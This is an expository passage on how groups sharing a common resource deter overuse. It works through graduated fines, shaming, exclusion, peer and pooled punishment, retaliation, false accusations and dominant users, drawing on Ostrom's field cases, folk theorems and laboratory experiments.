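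Ostrom found no resource users in the field who relied on a grim trigger. Participants in the laboratory also avoided it, although they punished one another in other ways.

A targeted penalty makes only the overuser bear the loss. Suppose the group bans the overuser for two rounds. The other three take 10 each in the first round, while the pool recovers, and 20 each in the second. With the 15 each took at the start, their total is 45 each, the same as three rounds of restraint would have brought them. The overuser ends up with 30 instead of 45. If the group identifies an overuser only one time in four, the ban has to last three rounds to deter overuse. The group must also be able to enforce the ban, which is difficult when it is hard to keep people out of the resource.

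### What repeated games can support

The general results on such threats are called folk theorems because game theorists knew the basic result before anyone published it. Roughly, if the same players meet repeatedly and are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could hold that player to. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in 1986 that this generally holds even when players must also find it worthwhile to carry out their punishments. In their construction, the players punish a deviator for a limited time and then reward those who helped punish.

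Patience here includes the chance of meeting again, so a fisher who expects to leave next season has a low d even if he is otherwise prudent. A known final round also weakens deterrence, because no punishment can follow it, and threats in earlier rounds may then lose credibility too.

The basic theorems assume that every player sees what every other player did. Later versions allow imperfect signals, as long as they help the group tell one player's breach from another's. A drop in the total resource does not meet that condition if any player could have caused it.

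Another assumption, that players face the same game every round, fits a living resource poorly. Users cannot keep playing once the resource is gone, so a user who can destroy it in one move can also make every later penalty impossible. Extensions to changing stocks generally need some guarantee that no player can permanently prevent the good outcomes.

Even where the assumptions hold, the theorems show only which outcomes are possible. With four patient users, the grim trigger can support equal shares of 15. If d is above about 0.78, it can also support one user taking 30 every round while the other three take 10 each. Both arrangements keep the pool at 120, and the theorems give no reason to expect the fairer one.

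### Fines, shame, exclusion and confiscation

Fines are the easiest penalty to adjust. A group can set any amount, raise it for repeat offenders and use the money to compensate the people harmed by the overuse. Fines work only on someone who can pay and would miss the money.

Confiscation deters overuse only if it takes more than the excess. If guards find the extra 15 units and put them back, the overuser is as well off as if he had kept the rule, and if they don't find them, he gains 7.5. In the Japanese village commons that Ostrom describes, the village kept the illegal harvest and also held the offender's tools and horses until he paid a fine.

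Exclusion can be by far the heaviest penalty. A user with a d of 0.9 who is permanently expelled from the pool loses future takings worth 135, so about a one in fifteen chance of expulsion is enough to deter them. Expulsion is almost no penalty for a user who is about to leave anyway.

Shaming takes little effort, and people can do it without knowing who the culprit is. In the experiments by Ostrom's group in which players could talk between rounds, they saw only the total taken but still berated whoever had taken too much. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom 1998) reports that remarks such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" were often enough to keep players to their agreements. When each player had 10 tokens to invest, they broke their agreements in 19 of 368 decisions (5 percent). With 25 tokens each, and so more room to overuse the pool, the rate was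 13 percent.

*Data on how abundance of resource inflows and punishment types affect resource extraction behavior* (Abatayo and Lynham, 2023) describes an experiment that compared monetary punishment with shaming. In groups of ten, 160 students chose between low and high effort in extracting a shared resource, without being able to talk. Those who chose low effort could then punish those who chose high effort. In half of the sessions, punishment took 5 tokens from the offender. In the others, it displayed the message "You have extracted too much! You're being greedy!" on the offender's screen.

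Out of 3,060 decisions, participants imposed the fine about 450 times and sent the rebuke about 410 times. They chose high effort 60 percent of the time, so neither penalty came close to ending overuse. These totals pool all the sessions and do not show which penalty restrained people more. No session went without penalties, so there is no baseline for measuring how much difference either one made.

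### Why first penalties are often small

The small first penalties in many long-lasting commons should not deter overuse, according to the deterrence condition. An overuser who gains 7.5 units and has a one-in-four chance of paying a 2-unit fine loses only half a unit to fines on average.

Small fines make more sense once honest people make mistakes. Suppose that honest users slip once in twenty rounds, a deliberate overuser offends in every round, and the group catches a quarter of all offences. Twelve rounds later, the records look like this:

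| | Honest users | Deliberate overusers |
|---|---|---|
| At least one offence on record | 14% | 97% |
| At least two offences on record | 1% | 84% |

If there are twenty honest users for every deliberate overuser, about three-quarters of the people with at least one offence on record are honest, compared with fewer than one in five of those with two or more. A group that waits for the second offence before penalising heavily will therefore mostly penalise deliberate overusers.

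An offender also learns from a first penalty what the rule is and that somebody is watching. Ostrom thought this reminder was often sufficient for people who had broken a rule in an emergency, and that a large fine might leave them resentful and less willing to comply later. Other users learn from the penalty that they are not the only ones holding back.

In the field cases, such a scale could extend from a token payment to expulsion. An offender in the Japanese villages might only have to give some sake to the detective who caught him. Fines rose with the seriousness of the offence and with the offender's reluctance to make amends, and the village could ultimately ostracise or banish him. In the Philippine *zanjeras*, members who missed a day's work on the dam owed a fine. Five of the nine societies in the federation collected these fines in full, and only one had serious trouble collecting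 them. The societies' by-laws typically also allowed them to suspend or expel members and confiscate their land, a grave threat where many landless people were competing for plots.

Some long-lasting commons start with large penalties. The Swiss village of Törbel, for example, set substantial fines for anyone who tried to take more than a fair share of the grazing, and the official who levied the fines kept half.

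It is hard to say how much the graduated scale itself contributes. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) covers 91 studies and finds the design principles well supported, but this finding does not separate the effect of one principle from the others. A village where people rarely cheat can also be lenient with less risk, so mild penalties may be partly a result of cooperation.

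Such a scale may act too late to protect some resources. An overuser who escapes punishment three times out of four will offend four times on average before the first small fine. A resource that regrows quickly can survive this, but a slow-growing one may not. Escalation also fails against someone who can take everything at once, because the larger penalties apply only to later offences.

### Fines with and without talk

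*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested in the laboratory whether people would pay to punish overuse. Participants in groups of eight each divided 25 tokens between a safe investment and a common pool. The experiments compared talk alone, penalties alone, and talk followed by penalties.

In the sessions with penalties, players first played ten rounds in which they saw what each person had put into the pool. They could then pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. A purely self-interested player would never do this, because the punisher pays the whole fee and shares the benefit with seven others. Players fined one another anyway, and did so more when the fee was low and the fine was large relative to the fee.

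In a later version, experienced players met to decide whether to have penalties, how large the fines should be and how much each person should put into the pool. The table gives earnings from the pool as a share of the most the group could have gained from it. A negative figure means players would have done better by putting nothing into the pool.

| What players could do | Before deducting fees and fines | After deducting them |
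|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor punish | −3% | −3% |
| Talk before every round | 62% | 62% |
| Punish only | 39% | Nothing left of the improvement |
| Talk once, then punish | 85% | 69% |
| Agree on their own rule and fines | 93% | 90% |

Penalties without discussion reduced overuse, but the fees and fines used up everything the group gained from the reduction. Groups that talked once beforehand and then used the same kind of penalty kept more than two-thirds of the possible gain. Groups that talked before every round but had no penalties did only slightly worse, and results varied a good deal among the groups that talked.

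The 90 percent in the last row needs some caution, because only four of the six groups adopted their own rule and fines. Those four broke their agreements 4 percent of the time. The two groups that declined defected 42 percent of the time and earned 56 percent of the maximum. Groups that can settle on a rule probably contain more people who would have cooperated anyway, so the gap between 93 and 56 percent overstates the effect of the agreement itself.

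In these experiments, the pool was the same every round, but *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, Holahan and colleagues, 2010) used one that grew and shrank while people harvested it. Five players moved figures around a grid on a computer screen to collect tokens worth 2 cents each. The grid started with 210 tokens, and new ones appeared near existing ones. A group that harvested patiently could collect about 665 in a four-minute period. At any moment, a player could give up one token to remove two from another player.

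The 33 groups played six periods each. In three periods, they could talk in a chat room beforehand, punish, or do both, and in the other three they could do neither. Groups that started without either option stripped the grid within about 90 seconds in the first period and even faster in the next two.

Talking raised the harvest by about 92 tokens a period. Before subtracting their cost, penalties changed it by 4 tokens, which is indistinguishable from zero. Groups that could talk early on continued to have good harvests after the chat room closed, while groups with early access to penalties had slightly smaller harvests later.

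Janssen and colleagues think players didn't know what a penalty was for. A player who lost two tokens might have harvested too much, too fast, or in the wrong place. Penalized players slowed down if their group had been able to talk, but otherwise behaved no differently from anyone else.

More troubling, groups that had both talk and penalties cooperated less once they lost both, whereas groups that had only talked kept cooperating after talk ended. The drop occurred in groups that had used the penalties. Punishing may have damaged their agreements, as Janssen and colleagues suggest, but groups that needed to punish may also have had weaker agreements to begin with.

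### Penalties without an agreed rule

Penalties work less well in the grid because there are so many ways to harvest badly that a fined player may not know what to change. In a public goods game, almost everyone can guess that a fine means "pay in more", but saying so still helps. In *Punish and Voice* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2013), groups of four played 30 rounds in which each player could put up to 20 units into a pot. In the middle ten rounds, players in some groups could pay 1 unit to take 3 from another player. Players in other groups could send a message stating how much one should contribute, with a reason chosen from a list of three, and players in a third set of groups could do both.

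| Middle-round option | Average contribution, rounds 16–20 | Average contribution, rounds 21–30, with the option gone |
|---|---|---|
| Message only | 9.9 | 5.1 |
| Penalty only | 10.7 | 3.8 |
| Message and penalty | 14.5 | 9.1 |

Messages alone worked well at first, but compliance then slipped because players faced no penalty for ignoring them. Players who could both send messages and punish did far less punishing than players who could only punish, and over the ten rounds they earned 31 percent more, net of penalty costs.

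Penalties matter less in other experiments. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2016) found that peer punishment raised neither cooperation nor yield in a setting where the return on contributions was not constant. This held whether or not players could also make informal agreements, and the agreements worked well without punishment. One likely reason for the difference is how freely players can communicate. People who can discuss a plan freely may settle most of the problem before anyone takes anything, so penalties add less than they do when players can send only a one-line message.

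Penalties can work even when the group didn't make the rule. In *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, Eriksson and Strimling (2012) sorted players by how much they had contributed in an earlier game and put the low contributors together. They then imposed a minimum contribution and a fine for anyone below it. Players could pay 1 unit to check a randomly chosen member and earned 3 for finding a cheat. When the minimum and the fine were both high, even the groups of low contributors generally complied and earned well.

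The deterrence condition explains much of the difference between this result and the one from the Colombian villages, where an outside rule did worse than conversation. The villagers faced an inspection one time in sixteen, while the students faced a large fine and their fellow players had a reason to look for offenders.

When players could vote on the minimum and the fine, however, the groups of low contributors were more likely to reject stricter rules, although they had the most to gain from them. People who usually contribute little may see a strict rule mainly as a threat to themselves. It is therefore risky to rely on a group to choose adequate penalties just because it would benefit from them.

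Groups may also need help learning what penalties are for. DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from regulatory failure*, had 72 groups of four students play a version of the token-harvesting game. Some groups began with penalties and no way to talk, so that they would experience arbitrary punishment. When these groups could talk later, half of them were told to discuss whether and why to use penalties, and to let both the punisher and the punished explain themselves.

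Groups with these instructions were more likely to coordinate their penalties and managed the resource better. Without the instructions, groups that had started with arbitrary punishment tended to drop penalties or use them crudely. Groups that could talk from the beginning quickly reached moderate cooperation through voluntary agreements, so they never learned to enforce them.

Allen Lee, who worked on the 2010 grid experiments, said in Arizona State University's *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) that groups who could talk almost always cooperated. Their voluntary agreements broke down only when one or two members ignored the rules.

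## Who pays for punishment, and when it backfires

Enforcing the rules against a member who ignores them takes time or money and may start a quarrel, while everyone who shares the resource benefits if the overuse stops. Each user would therefore prefer that others do the enforcing. Following the rules but leaving enforcement to others is called second-order free-riding.

Suppose one user has taken 30 from the pool of 120 and will do it again next round unless somebody fines them. Each of the other three would lose 7.5 from a second breach. A fine of 9 would prevent it, and imposing a fine costs the punisher a third of the amount, here 3. Any of the three would rather pay 3 than lose 7.5, but would most like a neighbour to pay instead.

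If they can't agree on who acts, each has to guess what the others will do. Let p be the chance that any one of them imposes the fine. In the equilibrium where all three behave alike, paying 3 for certain is exactly as bad as risking a loss of 7.5 if neither of the others acts:

3 = 7.5 × (1 − p)²

This makes p about 0.37, which leaves a 25 percent chance that nobody acts. That chance rises with the number of potential punishers, reaching 36 percent with ten people who would each lose 7.5.

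In a large group, punishing an overuser may cost any one user more than it saves them. Imagine a pool eight times the size, with 32 users. If one takes 15 too many and everyone shares the cost of repair, each of the others loses slightly less than 1. The overuser gains about 14, so a fine must exceed 14 to deter them, and imposing it costs nearly 5. Nobody would pay 5 to save 1, even though deterring the overuse would save the other 31 users 29 in total.

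Punishment can also disappear gradually. Gürerk (2007), in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*, points out that people who cooperate and punish earn less than people who cooperate and let others do the punishing. If users copy whoever earns most, fewer of them will punish, and once there are too few punishers, overuse will become profitable again.

### People who punish at a loss

Many people punish even when they have nothing to gain from it. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), 112 students played a public goods game in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens a round, and every token paid into the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four. In the version with penalties, players then saw what the others had paid and could assign each of them up to ten penalty points, each of which took away a tenth of the target's earnings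 for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three cost 4, five cost 9 and ten cost 30.

This price list made punishment cheaper when players shared it. A player who contributed nothing while the other three contributed everything earned 44 tokens, 12 more than under full cooperation. Three punishment points would take away 13.2 tokens, more than the gain. A single punisher would have to pay 4 tokens to assign all three points, but three punishers could assign one each for 1 token apiece.

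Some students played all ten rounds with the same partners. Others joined a newly mixed group every round, so a player who punished someone would probably never benefit from that person's improved behaviour.

| Average contribution, out of 20 | All rounds | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Same partners, no penalties | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Same partners, penalties | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| New group each round, no penalties | 3.7 | 1.9 |
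| New group each round, penalties | 11.5 | 12.3 |

The players knew that the tenth round was the last. Purely self-interested players would not have punished in that round, so they would have had no reason to contribute in it either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Yet players who kept the same partners contributed most at the end. Fehr and Gächter also ran a shorter version in which no two people met twice, and players still punished in the final round.

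Anger is a likely reason people punish at their own expense. In a separate questionnaire, 33 students imagined meeting a group member who had contributed 2 when the others had contributed between 14 and 18. Their median anger was 6 on a scale of 1 to 7. Anger makes the threat of punishment credible, because an angry person may carry it out even at a loss.

However, anger is not enough to sustain cooperation when punishment is expensive. In *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation*, Egas and Riedl (2008) varied the fee punishers paid and the fine their targets paid, using an unusually broad pool of participants. Cooperation lasted only when the fee was low and the fine was high. A resource where each penalty means a long confrontation may therefore need some other source of enforcement.

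### Moving to groups with penalties

Fehr and Gächter decided who would play with penalties. People given the choice might avoid them, especially since the early rounds are often expensive. Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested this in an experiment published in 2006. Each session had twelve players, who chose in each of 30 rounds between a community with no sanctions and one where members could reward or punish one another. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the target, and each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1.

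Most players avoided the sanctioning community at first. Those who joined early contributed heavily and punished free-riders hard, which reduced earnings for a while. Contributions then rose, actual punishment became unnecessary, and nearly everyone joined.

In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. The table gives results for the last round. A player earned 40 tokens if nobody in the community contributed, and 52 if everyone contributed everything and nobody used sanctions.

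| | Chose the sanctioning community | Contribution there, out of 20 | Earnings there | Earnings without sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 93% | 19.3 | 51.4 | 41.9 |
| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Utrecht | 92% | 18.2 | 49.1 | 41.3 |
| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| Nuremberg | 88% | 18.9 | 50.6 | 42.0 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 | 45.8 | 41.4 |
| Bologna | 81% | 16.1 | 48.0 | 41.8 |
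| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 | 42.6 | 41.3 |

Five of the seven cities met every criterion the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford and Warsaw, the difference in earnings was too small or too variable to be statistically significant. Measuring the last round also gives the most favorable result, because the heavy early losses are over by then.

Later experiments in Gürerk's thesis help explain the migration. A community that could only reward did poorly, because cooperators mostly rewarded other cooperators and free-riders had little to fear. When newcomers to a community with punishment saw how earlier players had done, they were less reluctant to join and lost less before reaching full cooperation.

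These results apply only partly to fisheries. In the experiment, each community had its own pot, so free-riders who stayed behind took nothing from the people who left. But a fisher who refuses to join a village's scheme still fishes in the same water, so the members pay for enforcement among themselves while the outsider catches the fish they leave.

### Paying an enforcer in advance

With pooled enforcement, users pay in advance for a shared enforcer who monitors and punishes for all of them. They pay whether or not anyone breaks a rule. Suppose ten users can either fine overusers themselves, at a cost of 3 units per fine, or each pay 1 unit a round for a guard. The guard costs 10 units a round in total, so it is cheaper than peer punishment only when there are four or more offences a round.

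A guard makes it easier to spot second-order free-riders, the people who leave punishment to others. Under peer punishment, nobody can identify them until somebody offends, so they can become more common unnoticed in years without offences. When a guard's wages are due every round, an unpaid share is noticed at once, and the guard can fine the person who owes it. In the example, any certain fine above 1 makes paying the share cheaper than withholding it.

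Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) compare peer and pooled punishment in *Egoistic punishment outcompetes altruistic punishment in the spatial public goods game*, using a model where strategies spread if they earn more. A peer punisher's costs rise with the number of free-riders in the group, while a pooled punisher pays a fixed amount. If anyone can meet anyone, peer punishers who get nothing in return die out. Pooled punishers can prevail, but only if they also penalise people who contribute to the pot without paying for enforcement, such as group members who don't pay their share of a guard's wages.

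Li and colleagues then simulated punishers who recover some of their losses from the free-riders they punish. These punishers could survive under both arrangements, even when people who did not fund enforcement faced no penalty. Pooled enforcement sometimes produced a cycle. Punishers drove back free-riders, cooperators who did not fund enforcement displaced the punishers, and free-riders returned to exploit the cooperators. Moderate fines worked best because very high fines hurt pooled punishers.

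Unlike the simulated agents, which responded only to earnings, real people also care about why somebody is punishing them. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* pools four experiments in which 3,099 people decided how to divide $20, knowing that a third party could punish them. They were less likely to split the money evenly when the punisher earned money from punishing. Better feedback and a change to the game that stopped punishers from penalising fair players partly offset this effect. A village that lets its guards keep part of the fines should therefore make it easy to see that only rule-breakers pay them.

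The group can also fund enforcement out of the resource itself. In the voting experiment by Eriksson and Strimling, the reward for finding a cheat came out of the common pot, so nobody could refuse to contribute. But players still paid for their own inspections, so they still had an incentive to let others inspect.

### Punishing people who cooperate

Penalties can protect a resource only if they fall mainly on the people who overuse it. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, found that in some places penalties did not fall this way. They studied 1,120 students in 16 cities, in groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds with penalties and ten without. Each token spent on punishment took 3 from the target, a simpler price list that Fehr and Gächter had introduced in 2002.

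Everywhere, some players punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. Players in Boston did very little of this, but those in Muscat and Athens punished generous contributors about as harshly as free-riders.

| City | Average contribution without penalties | Average contribution with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
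| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In five of the 16 cities, the option to punish did not significantly change contributions. Players contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). Antisocial punishment weakens deterrence because a free-rider who expects to be fined even after contributing more has less reason to change.

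Players who had been punished in one round were more likely to punish cooperators in the next, which suggests they wanted revenge. Some may also have disliked looking bad next to generous players, or wanted to earn more than everyone else. Some of these penalties were probably well meant. A player who fined someone for contributing the same amount as they did may have wanted both of them to contribute more.

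Antisocial punishment was more common in countries where courts and police were weak and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. With one group of students per city, it is hard to tell which of these, if either, is the cause. Still, the pattern suggests that informal penalties cannot easily replace weak courts. They may work best where people already trust the law to be fair and think revenge is wrong.

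Groups can also punish people for breaking a harmful norm. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* gives the example of cultures that punish people for breaching norms of sexual purity. Users of a shared resource might penalise a neighbour for reporting overuse to outsiders. Peer punishment makes people conform to what the group expects, so it helps protect the resource only if the group expects restraint.

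### Revenge and how to limit it

Suppose the punished user can retaliate. In the pool of 120, a neighbour pays 3 to fine the overuser 9. The overuser then pays 3 to take 9 from the neighbour, who has now lost 12 to prevent a loss of 7.5. If the fines go to nobody, the exchange has destroyed 24 units, whereas the original overuse cost the group 15. A neighbour who expects retaliation will not impose the fine, so an overuser can benefit from a reputation for retaliating without ever doing so.

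According to the review *Punishment*, most experiments that find punishment useful make such feuds difficult because they prevent the punished person from retaliating, for example by reshuffling the groups each round. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, even players who kept the same partners couldn't track any individual, because the others' contributions appeared in a new random order each round. Players also saw only the total penalty they had received, whereas villagers usually know who reported them.

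Hiding the punisher's identity only partly prevents revenge. Herrmann and colleagues also kept it secret, but players who wanted revenge could guess that a high contributor had fined them. Secrecy protects the actual punisher by shifting some of the risk to others who look like punishers but did not impose the fine.

A group can make revenge less effective by acting together. If the three neighbours each pay 1 unit to take 3 from the overuser, the overuser still loses 9. Taking 9 back from each of them would cost the overuser another 9. If the overuser retaliates against just one, chosen at random, each neighbour loses 4 on average, including the fee, which is still less than the 7.5 they save by preventing another breach. A rule against penalising anyone for imposing a valid penalty would also help, provided somebody can judge which penalties were valid.

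Another way is to give only one member the power to punish. In *Group leaders establish cooperative norms that persist in subsequent interactions*, groups with a punishing leader contributed about as much as groups where everybody could punish, but they kept more of their earnings. They earned more even after adjusting for differences in contributions. A single punisher can't duplicate somebody else's penalty, and the others can't retaliate. But the group then depends on how that powerful member behaves.

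The same review also describes work by Nikiforakis in which punished players were less likely to cooperate if they saw the other players' earnings instead of their contributions. A list of earnings draws attention to who is ahead, and free-riders often are. Groups that publish records may do better to show how much each member took rather than how much each earned.

### When the innocent pay

False accusations raise the fine needed for deterrence, and honest users bear part of the cost. If p is the chance of fining a guilty user, e the chance of fining an innocent one in the same round, and G the gain from overuse, the fine F must satisfy

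(p − e) × F > G

and at the smallest fine that deters, an honest user loses on average

e × G / (p − e)

In the earlier example, with p at 25 percent and e at 5 percent, the minimum fine was 37.5, and an honest user lost an average of about 1.9 a round, or an eighth of a take of 15. Both figures rise steeply as the group gets worse at telling the guilty from the innocent. When e is 15 percent, the fine must exceed 75 and an honest user loses more than 11 a round on average. When e equals p, no fine deters anyone.

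Successful deterrence also increases the share of penalties that fall on innocent users. At the original error rates, if one user in ten overuses the pool, 64 percent of the people fined are innocent. If deterrence cuts overuse to one user in a hundred, that share rises to 95 percent. The group may then decide that its penalties are absurd and drop them, even though they are keeping overuse rare.

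The obvious remedy is to demand more evidence. The table compares several ways of doing this, assuming that two watchers make mistakes independently and that an appeal clears four out of five innocent people and one in ten guilty people.

| What it takes to impose a fine | Guilty users fined | Innocent users fined | Fine must exceed | Average loss to an honest user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A report from one watcher | 25% | 5% | 37.5 | 1.9 |
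| A report from either of two watchers | 44% | 10% | 22.1 | 2.2 |
| Reports from both watchers | 6% | 0.25% | 125 | 0.3 |
| A report from one watcher, upheld on appeal | 22.5% | 1% | 34.9 | 0.3 |

Requiring two reports protects the innocent, but so many guilty users escape that the fine must exceed the entire pool to deter overuse. An innocent user would pay it only once in 400 rounds on average, but a single fine might ruin them. The appeal lowers both the necessary fine and honest users' losses because it checks each accusation again without requiring a second witness to every offence.

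An appeal takes somebody's time, and its outcome is only as reliable as the evidence. Checking a disputed reading against a second meter may settle the matter, but if the only evidence is one neighbour's word against another's, the hearing may mostly favour the better speaker.

### Ways back into good standing

Mistakes are most serious when the penalty is permanent. If four honest users each face a 5 percent chance of wrongful expulsion every round, the group has an 87 percent chance of expelling at least one of them within ten rounds. A two-round ban for each accusation would still be a substantial loss, keeping an honest user out about 9 percent of the time, but the user would be able to return.

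Guilty users also need a way to regain good standing, either after a fixed period or by making amends, particularly if the group can't physically keep them away from the resource. The threat of losing the others' goodwill can't deter someone who has already lost it permanently, but a user who can regain good standing has a reason to stop overusing the pool.

The token-harvesting experiment by DeCaro and colleagues offers some evidence on how groups can repair relations after a penalty. Some groups were told to discuss their penalties and hear both sides, an approach based on restorative justice. While chat and penalties were available, these groups collected a median of 398 tokens a round after subtracting penalty costs, compared with 348 for groups that could talk and punish but did not receive the instructions.

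The difference was largest among groups that had started with penalties and no way to talk. Their median was 421 tokens with the instructions and 352 without them. The gap remained after the researchers took away both chat and penalties. In the earlier grid experiment, by contrast, cooperation fell when groups that had been able to talk and punish lost both options. Explaining a penalty may make it less damaging to an agreement.

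Groups that agreed to punish jointly did best, with a median of 428.5 tokens in the last round of talking. One player explained why joint punishment might prevent revenge: "you cant retaliate against 3 people as easily." But only nine groups chose it, and they may have been better organised to begin with. More than half of all groups decided not to use penalties, often because they saw only the expense and the risk of abuse.

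The instructions covered several things at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the hearings. Participants also couldn't lose their place in the group. The experiment is therefore better evidence for discussing penalties than for any particular way of readmitting an offender.

### Whether the group comes out ahead

Punishment can increase cooperation and still lower a group's earnings. In the 16-city experiment, each extra token contributed to the pot raised the group's total earnings by 0.6 tokens, while each token spent on punishment reduced them by 4, counting the fee and the fine. Each token spent on punishment therefore had to bring in nearly 7 extra tokens of contributions to break even. In Boston, penalties raised contributions by 8.7 tokens per player per round, which added about 5.2 tokens to earnings before fees and fines. Spending about 1.3 tokens per player per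 round on punishment would have cancelled that gain. In Athens, contributions were no higher with penalties, so punishment only reduced earnings.

The gain also takes time. In Fehr and Gächter's groups with fixed partners, 89 percent of the players who were fined for contributing less than everything contributed more in the next round, by an average of 4.6 tokens. That raised the group's earnings by 2.8 tokens, so even a penalty that destroyed only 4 tokens would have needed two rounds to pay off. In the first round, groups with penalties earned about 40 percent less than groups without them. Groups with penalties earned more from the fourth round if partners were fixed, and in the ninth if groups were newly mixed. By the last round, they earned about 20 and 10 percent more, respectively.

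A short experiment can therefore make punishment look wasteful when a longer one would not. The common-pool experiment that compared the effects of discussion and fines gives another reason for doubt, because penalties without discussion reduced overuse but used up everything the group had gained.

Some researchers argue that people who punish tend to end up poorer. In one set of repeated two-player games, the option to punish increased cooperation but not average earnings, and players who avoided punishing earned more. *When Punishment Pays* objects that punishing in those games took the place of cooperating, whereas most experiments let people contribute first and punish afterwards. Two players also have little need for fines, because each can respond to the other by withholding cooperation. In a larger group, withholding cooperation hurts everybody, while a fine can target only the free-rider.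 These differences are a good reason not to apply the two-player result to a shared fishery, but they do not show that fines pay for themselves there.

The wider evidence is inconclusive. *Punishment* discusses a meta-analysis covering 18 societies, which found that allowing punishment increased cooperation more in wealthy, high-trust societies than in poorer, low-trust ones. The meta-analysis also found signs that journals had favoured studies with positive results, so the average effect may be smaller than published. Laboratory games may understate or overstate the benefits of punishment. A village that has shared a forest for generations has had much longer than ten rounds to make up for the losses from its early penalties, but its members can also remember for years who fined them.

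## When the overuser is stronger than those who would punish it

A penalty that deters an ordinary user may be far too small to deter a dominant one. Suppose one of the four users of the pool of 120 takes 45 units while the other three take their usual 15. Together they remove 90, leaving 30, which grows back to only 60. To refill the pool in one round, everyone must then take nothing, so each user gives up 15. The dominant user first takes 30 more than its share and then loses 15, so it still gains 15 overall.

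Suppose the dominant user gains 15 from overuse and each of the other three users can impose a loss of 6. All three together can take away 18, which is enough to deter the overuse, but any two can take away only 12, which leaves the dominant user 3 ahead.

A dominant user may also refuse to share in the repair. If it keeps taking its 15 while the others take nothing, its net gain is the full 30, and it would take six such neighbours to deter it. The repair takes longer because the pool grows from 60 to only 90, so the others have to hold back for a second round and lose 25 each instead of 15.

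| Who bears the later loss | Dominant user's net gain from taking 45 | After two neighbours punish | After three neighbours punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four equally | 15 | 3 | −3 |
| Only the other three | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| The dominant user bears half | 0 | −12 | −18 |

When one neighbour could deter the overuser alone, each hoped that somebody else would do it. In the first row of the table, the penalty works only if all three neighbours take part, so none can leave it to the others. Each now risks punishing in vain. Suppose a neighbour loses 2 by helping to impose a loss of 6, and preventing another breach saves each neighbour 15. Joining in is then worthwhile only if there is at least a 2 in 15 chance that both of the others will too. If they decide independently, each must be at least about 37 percent likely to act. Neighbours who think the others are less likely than that to act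 will all stay out, although all three would gain by acting together.

The dominant user can add to those doubts by excusing one neighbour from the repair, which leaves that neighbour little reason to help the other two. It can also threaten revenge. Joining the punishment saves a neighbour 13 after the fee, so a believable threat to take more than 13 from anyone who punishes is enough to stop all three.

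### A large user with something to lose

In the last row of the table, nobody needs to punish the dominant user. It bears half of the later loss and values the next round as much as this one, so by overusing the resource it gains 30 now and loses 30 later. If it bore more than half, overuse would leave it worse off.

The economist Mancur Olson made a more general version of this point in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Members of a large group usually won't contribute to something that benefits them all, because each gets only a small part of the benefit. But one member may have so much at stake that it gains even by providing the benefit alone. The others then benefit without contributing, which Olson described as the small exploiting the great.

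Suppose the users of a pool lose 30 units a round to poachers, and a guard who costs 10 would stop them. Four equal users lose 7.5 each, so none of them would hire the guard alone. A user who normally takes half of the catch loses 15, and would hire the guard even if the others paid nothing.

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom describes California's Raymond Basin, where the city of Pasadena pumped about as much water as all the other users combined. For about ten years, Pasadena refilled the basin with floodwater at its own expense, although all the users benefited. When the others later refused to share in cutting back, Pasadena sued them. Nearly all the users, including Pasadena, then agreed to proportional cuts.

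A user can take a large share of the catch but bear little of the later loss. A fleet that takes half the fish in a bay and then moves to the next has no reason to protect the first. Fikret Berkes and colleagues described such fleets in *Globalization, Roving Bandits, and Marine Resources* (2006), borrowing the term "roving bandits" from Olson.

Even a large user that stays put has reason to protect only the stock, not its neighbours' shares.

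### What kings took from people

Cox and colleagues' experiment with bosses and kings shows what people do with this kind of power when nobody can punish them. In it, 280 students played once, anonymously, in 70 groups of four. Thirty-six groups played with a common pool of $120. Nine of these had equal players, eight had a boss and nineteen had a king. The other 34 groups played the matching public goods games.

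Players kept $1 of every $3 they took from the pool, and all four shared equally the money left in it. Taking $3 therefore earned a player $1 and cost everyone, including that player, 75 cents. Purely self-interested players would all take the maximum. If all four took $30, the group would earn $40, compared with $120 if nobody took anything.

Groups of equal players earned well above the minimum. In the common-pool games, groups with a boss left slightly less in the pool than groups of equal players, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Groups with a king left significantly less than either of the other two.

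The three players who moved before the king took about $17 each, leaving about $70. The king then took about $48 on average. These averages imply that the group earned about $55, of which the king received about $22 and the others about $11 each. By taking the $48, the king gained only $4 and cost each of the others $12.

The weaker players caused part of the damage by taking more when they knew a king would move after them than players took in the equal game. Holding back would probably not have protected them, because the amount they left had no significant effect on what the last player did.

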